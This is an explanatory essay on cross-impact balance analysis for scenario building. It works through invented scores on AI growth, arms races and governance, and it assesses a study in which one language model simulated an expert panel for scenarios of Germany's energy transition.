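The three curves a panellist draws to 2035 show which developments she expects together, but not whether one would bring about another. In cross-impact balance analysis, experts judge this by scoring how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the conditions of every other dimension. A computer then keeps the configurations whose conditions support one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the method in 2001 for a study of the European electricity market and published it in 2006.

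Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, traces cross-impact methods to Gordon and Hayward, who introduced the first one in 1968. Critics objected that expert judgements were a poor basis for complex quantitative calculations. Weimer-Jehle's version, cross-impact balance analysis, needs only addition and a comparison of totals.

### Scores and totals

Scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Each score covers one development's direct influence on another, so the effect of an arms race on governance and the reverse effect have separate scores. If an expert thinks that fast growth weakens governance only by setting off an arms race, she should score the influence of growth on governance as 0, because the score for the arms race already covers it.

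The table below contains invented scores for the three dimensions of growth, relations between states and governance.

| Influence of | On fast growth | On an arms race | On weak governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow growth | – | −1 | 0 |
| Arms race | +2 | – | +2 |
| Cooperation | −1 | – | −2 |
| Weak governance | +1 | +1 | – |
| Strong governance | −2 | −2 | – |

The scores for slow growth, cooperation and strong governance are equal in size but opposite in sign. An arms race, for example, has a score of +2 for weak governance and −2 for strong governance. Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for a dimension's conditions add up to zero, because whatever promotes one condition holds back its alternatives.

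To test a configuration, the computer adds up the support that each condition receives from the others. It then adds up the support that the alternative condition would receive from the same sources. The configuration passes if each condition's total is at least as high as its alternative's.

| Configuration | Condition | Its support | Support for the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, arms race, weak governance | Fast growth | 2 + 1 = 3 | −3 | Holds |
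| | Arms race | 2 + 1 = 3 | −3 | Holds |
| | Weak governance | 1 + 2 = 3 | −3 | Holds |
| Fast growth, cooperation, strong governance | Fast growth | −1 − 2 = −3 | 3 | Fails |
| | Cooperation | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 | Holds (tie) |
| | Strong governance | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 | Holds |

The first configuration survives, but the second fails because cooperation and strong governance both slow growth. Of the other six, only the one that combines slow growth, cooperation and strong governance survives, with totals of 3, 3 and 2.

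The consistency check in morphological analysis removes only incompatible pairs, so it kept the combination of fast growth, cooperation and strong governance. Cross-impact balance analysis also requires the rest of the configuration to support each condition, and fast growth fails this test. A single score can change the result. If the experts believed that cooperating states would share their research, and raised the influence of cooperation on fast growth from −1 to +2, the total for fast growth would rise to 0 and the configuration would survive on a tie.

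The method can also reveal connections that nobody entered. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five acquaintances who each approve of a statement, reject it or have no opinion, and who influence one another to different degrees. Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent with these influences. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

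Such connections would be hard to find by thought alone. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) calculates that ten dimensions have 90 possible influences on one another, about half of which typically matter. He cites psychological research suggesting that people can reliably handle only about seven interacting elements at once, and possibly fewer.

### Directions, interventions and the order of events

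The scores show a scenario writer the direction of each influence, which average ratings and correlations can't show. In the example, the experts judge that an arms race promotes weak governance (+2) more than weak governance promotes an arms race (+1).

An analyst can also test an intervention by fixing one condition, as if a government had imposed it, and checking only the others. If a treaty guarantees cooperation, only slow growth with strong governance survives. If a law guarantees strong governance instead, slow growth with cooperation survives, but so does fast growth with an arms race, because fast growth and the arms race each tie for the highest score. With these invented scores, a treaty would therefore prevent the arms race more reliably than a law.

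But strength and direction don't determine the order of events. Suppose the world starts with fast growth, cooperation and weak governance. Cooperation is unstable, because fast growth and weak governance support an arms race by a total of 3. Weak governance is unstable too, because strong governance has a total of 1 and weak governance −1. If relations between states change first, an arms race begins and the world settles there, with growth still fast and governance still weak. If governance changes first, it becomes strong and, together with cooperation, slows growth, so the world settles into slow growth, cooperation and strong governance.

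Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for such adjustments. One changes every unsupported condition at once, another starts with the condition under the greatest pressure, and a third starts with the dimension that reacts fastest. The set of surviving configurations is the same under all these rules, but the choice of rule can change which one a given starting point leads to. An analyst who wants a pathway therefore has to ask experts how quickly each dimension reacts, as well as how strongly it influences the others.

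The two surviving scenarios in the example are also opposites, one with every dangerous condition and the other with every safe one. Weimer-Jehle discusses such "bipolar" results among the method's practical difficulties. A planner may be more interested in mixed futures, and can check which scores would have to change to make one stable.

### Cross-impact studies of AI

There seems to be no published study in which human experts scored how individual conditions affect one another in order to build AI risk scenarios, though a small or little-known one may exist. ZIRIUS, Weimer-Jehle's institute in Stuttgart, says on its web page *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* that researchers typically use cross-impact balance analysis for energy, climate and sustainability. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes its use for crises that spread across several global systems.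 It notes that the scores can come from literature reviews, consultations with experts or "experienced estimation", so it is worth checking whether experts provided the scores in any study that uses the method.

Koessler and Schuett "encourage" AGI companies to use cross-impact analysis, but they call Delphi surveys "strongly recommended". They cite the study by Kilian and colleagues as an example of applying cross-impact analysis to AI, although its respondents rated each condition separately.

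The British Government Office for Science came closer to a cross-impact study when it included an exercise on how dimensions affect one another in its workshops on AI in 2030. The forecasting platform Metaculus organised a related workshop, AI Pathways, with the Future of Life Institute to look for policies that would reduce existential risk from AI. The organisers described four possible states of the world in 2030 and asked experts which developments would play a large role in bringing about each. Professional forecasters also took part to add probabilities. The experts linked developments to scenarios they were given, whereas in a cross-impact study they would judge how the developments influence one another.

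A small study of AI risk would be feasible. With five dimensions of two conditions each, as in the British project, an expert would need to give only 40 of the 80 scores, because the other 40 are the same scores with opposite signs. At one minute per score, this would take 40 minutes.

### A panel simulated by one language model

A language model can produce scores much faster than people. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) replaced the human panel with a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to build scenarios of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The study dates from spring 2026 and had not been peer-reviewed.

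The model played five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Under its instructions, the experts had to challenge one another and not agree too quickly, but still reach one joint answer on each item. They chose 15 dimensions, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and defined three conditions for each. They then scored how each condition affects those in the other dimensions, from −3 to +3. The 15 dimensions have 210 directed links with nine scores each, so the full table contains 1,890 scores.

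The simulated panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross used these ratings to vary the scores at random in 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest. The standard deviation grew by half between 2025 and 2050. Each run produced a sequence of configurations at five-year intervals, and Ross and Ross added further random shocks to test how easily the configurations changed.

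These variations can show whether a result depends on scores that the model gave low confidence ratings. However, a wrong score with a high confidence rating will vary least across the runs. The confidence ratings come from the same source as the scores, so they aren't an independent check on them.

Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so there is no evidence on how closely the simulated scores match those that energy specialists would give. They published the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so readers can look up the reasons for each score. That is more than most human panels provide, but a specialist could still disagree with a score that has a plausible reason.

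The five simulated experts also share one model's knowledge and errors, so they can differ only in how the model plays their roles. Real specialists may have learned different things from different careers. Ross and Ross mention that several AI models could act as separate experts instead. That would help if the models make different mistakes, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

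Energy specialists could test the model's scores directly by scoring a random 200 of the 1,890 influences without seeing its answers. The analysts could then measure how far the two sets of scores differ, put the human scores into the table and check whether it still produces the same configurations. Running the simulated panel several times with the same instructions would show how much its scores vary by chance.

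### From 10,000 runs to one story

Not all the dates in the simulated panel's energy pathway follow from the influence scores. The panel treated some dimensions, including public acceptance and the strictness of climate policy, as changing between periods with set probabilities. In the pathway that Ross and Ross present in detail, policy becomes strict in 2045 and public acceptance falls in the final period because of random changes of this kind. Another run with the same scores could have put either change in a different year, or left it out.

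The story also doesn't fully match its numbers. Ross and Ross describe a "decisive shift" in 2035, but the underlying emissions figures they report stay flat through 2040 and change in 2045. They warn that causal language in the story is an interpretation, and that a configuration can pass the test even if its conditions are hard to reconcile in a story.

Another simulated group, of ten stakeholders, selected this pathway from four candidates. It was instructed to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, a normative choice that would not suit a study of AI risk.

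Ross and Ross argue that their approach could produce new scenarios in days instead of months and help regions that can't afford expert workshops. They present it as an alternative or a supplement to human panels, and organisers can step in at any stage. Until someone has compared its results with those of human panels, it is safer to use it as a supplement. For instance, a simulated panel could draft a table of influences on AI development, and human experts could concentrate on the scores that determine which configurations are kept. To reduce the risk that experts just accept the draft, organisers could collect the experts' scores before showing them the model's.

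### The number of judgements

The number of scores grows roughly with the square of the number of conditions. Fifteen dimensions with three conditions each need 1,890 scores, and thirty such dimensions need 7,830. The 46 conditions in the study by Kilian and colleagues would need 1,962 scores, twice the number of pairs in a consistency check, because experts would score each pair in both directions. At one minute per score, those 1,962 scores would take an expert almost 33 hours.

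Analysts can save time by first asking experts which dimensions influence which others. For fifteen dimensions, this takes 210 short questions. If half of the influences matter, experts then have 945 scores to give. Analysts can also divide the table by subject, so that specialists in international relations score the effects of an arms race and engineers score the effects of faster growth. But the finished table may then represent a view of the future that no single expert holds, as can also happen when ratings are averaged separately.

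The choice of dimensions, which analysts usually make, is especially important because of the pressure to keep the table small. In the example, fast growth with an arms race and strong governance fails only because weak governance has a total of 3. Suppose the analysts add a fourth dimension, whether a major AI accident occurs, and the experts give an accident a score of −3 for weak governance and 0 for the other two dimensions. The total for weak governance falls to 0, and strong governance survives on a tie. As long as the other conditions support an accident, or at least do not oppose it, the whole configuration survives, and readers see a future that the analysis would have excluded without the fourth dimension.

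### Experts who disagree about an influence

Averaging the scores can cancel out opposed views, as it can with separate ratings. Suppose half the panel thinks an arms race would lead governments to waive their rules, and scores its effect on weak governance as +2. The other half thinks governments would take strict control of their developers, and scores the effect as −2. The two halves agree on all the other scores in the example.

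| Scores used | Arms race on weak governance | Surviving configuration with an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | +2 | Fast growth, arms race, weak governance |
| Second camp | −2 | Fast growth, arms race, strong governance |
| Average | 0 | Fast growth, arms race, weak governance |

The average implies that an arms race has no effect on governance, which nobody on the panel believes. It also rules out the second camp's scenario. The scenario with weak governance remains because fast growth still supports weak governance by 1 point, so a minor influence that both camps accept determines the result on a question where they strongly disagree. The scenario with slow growth, cooperation and strong governance remains in all three cases.

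Weimer-Jehle's book covers several ways to handle such disagreement, including adding up the experts' tables, running a Delphi survey and discussing the scores in a group. Another is to calculate the surviving configurations separately for each expert's table and then compare them. This keeps each person's judgements together, like Tapio's grouping of whole responses. The comparison would show that half the panel considers an arms race stable with weak governance and half with strong governance, and the analysts could develop both scenarios. But every expert has to complete the whole table, so the work can't be divided by subject.

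### Support and probability

An expert can complete the table without saying how likely any condition is. If one expert thinks an arms race has a 5 per cent chance and another thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, they may still agree on all twelve scores, and the computer will then return the same two scenarios for both. A larger total doesn't make a scenario more probable either, since doubling every score would double the totals but produce the same scenarios.

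This matters when analysts use the surviving scenarios to estimate risk. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that methods without probabilities are problematic for this purpose, because risk assessors usually want an estimate that may be too high but not too low. Suppose the scenario with fast growth, an arms race and strong governance has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. It adds one percentage point to the total risk, which an analyst who considers only the two surviving scenarios in the example would miss.

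Adding scores also assumes that each influence stays the same whatever else happens. Strong governance might slow growth considerably when states cooperate but hardly at all during an arms race in which governments exempt their own developers from the rules. A single score can't represent both effects. Ross and Ross allowed for one such case by strengthening the effect of fast permits on the electricity grid when public acceptance is high. Analysts can also use separate tables for different circumstances, but each table requires more scores.

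Salo and colleagues propose a version in which experts make probability statements about conditions and how they depend on one another. As a simpler addition, analysts could show experts the surviving configurations and some that failed, and ask for the probability of each. If the experts considered a failed configuration likely, the analysts could ask them which influence the table had missed.
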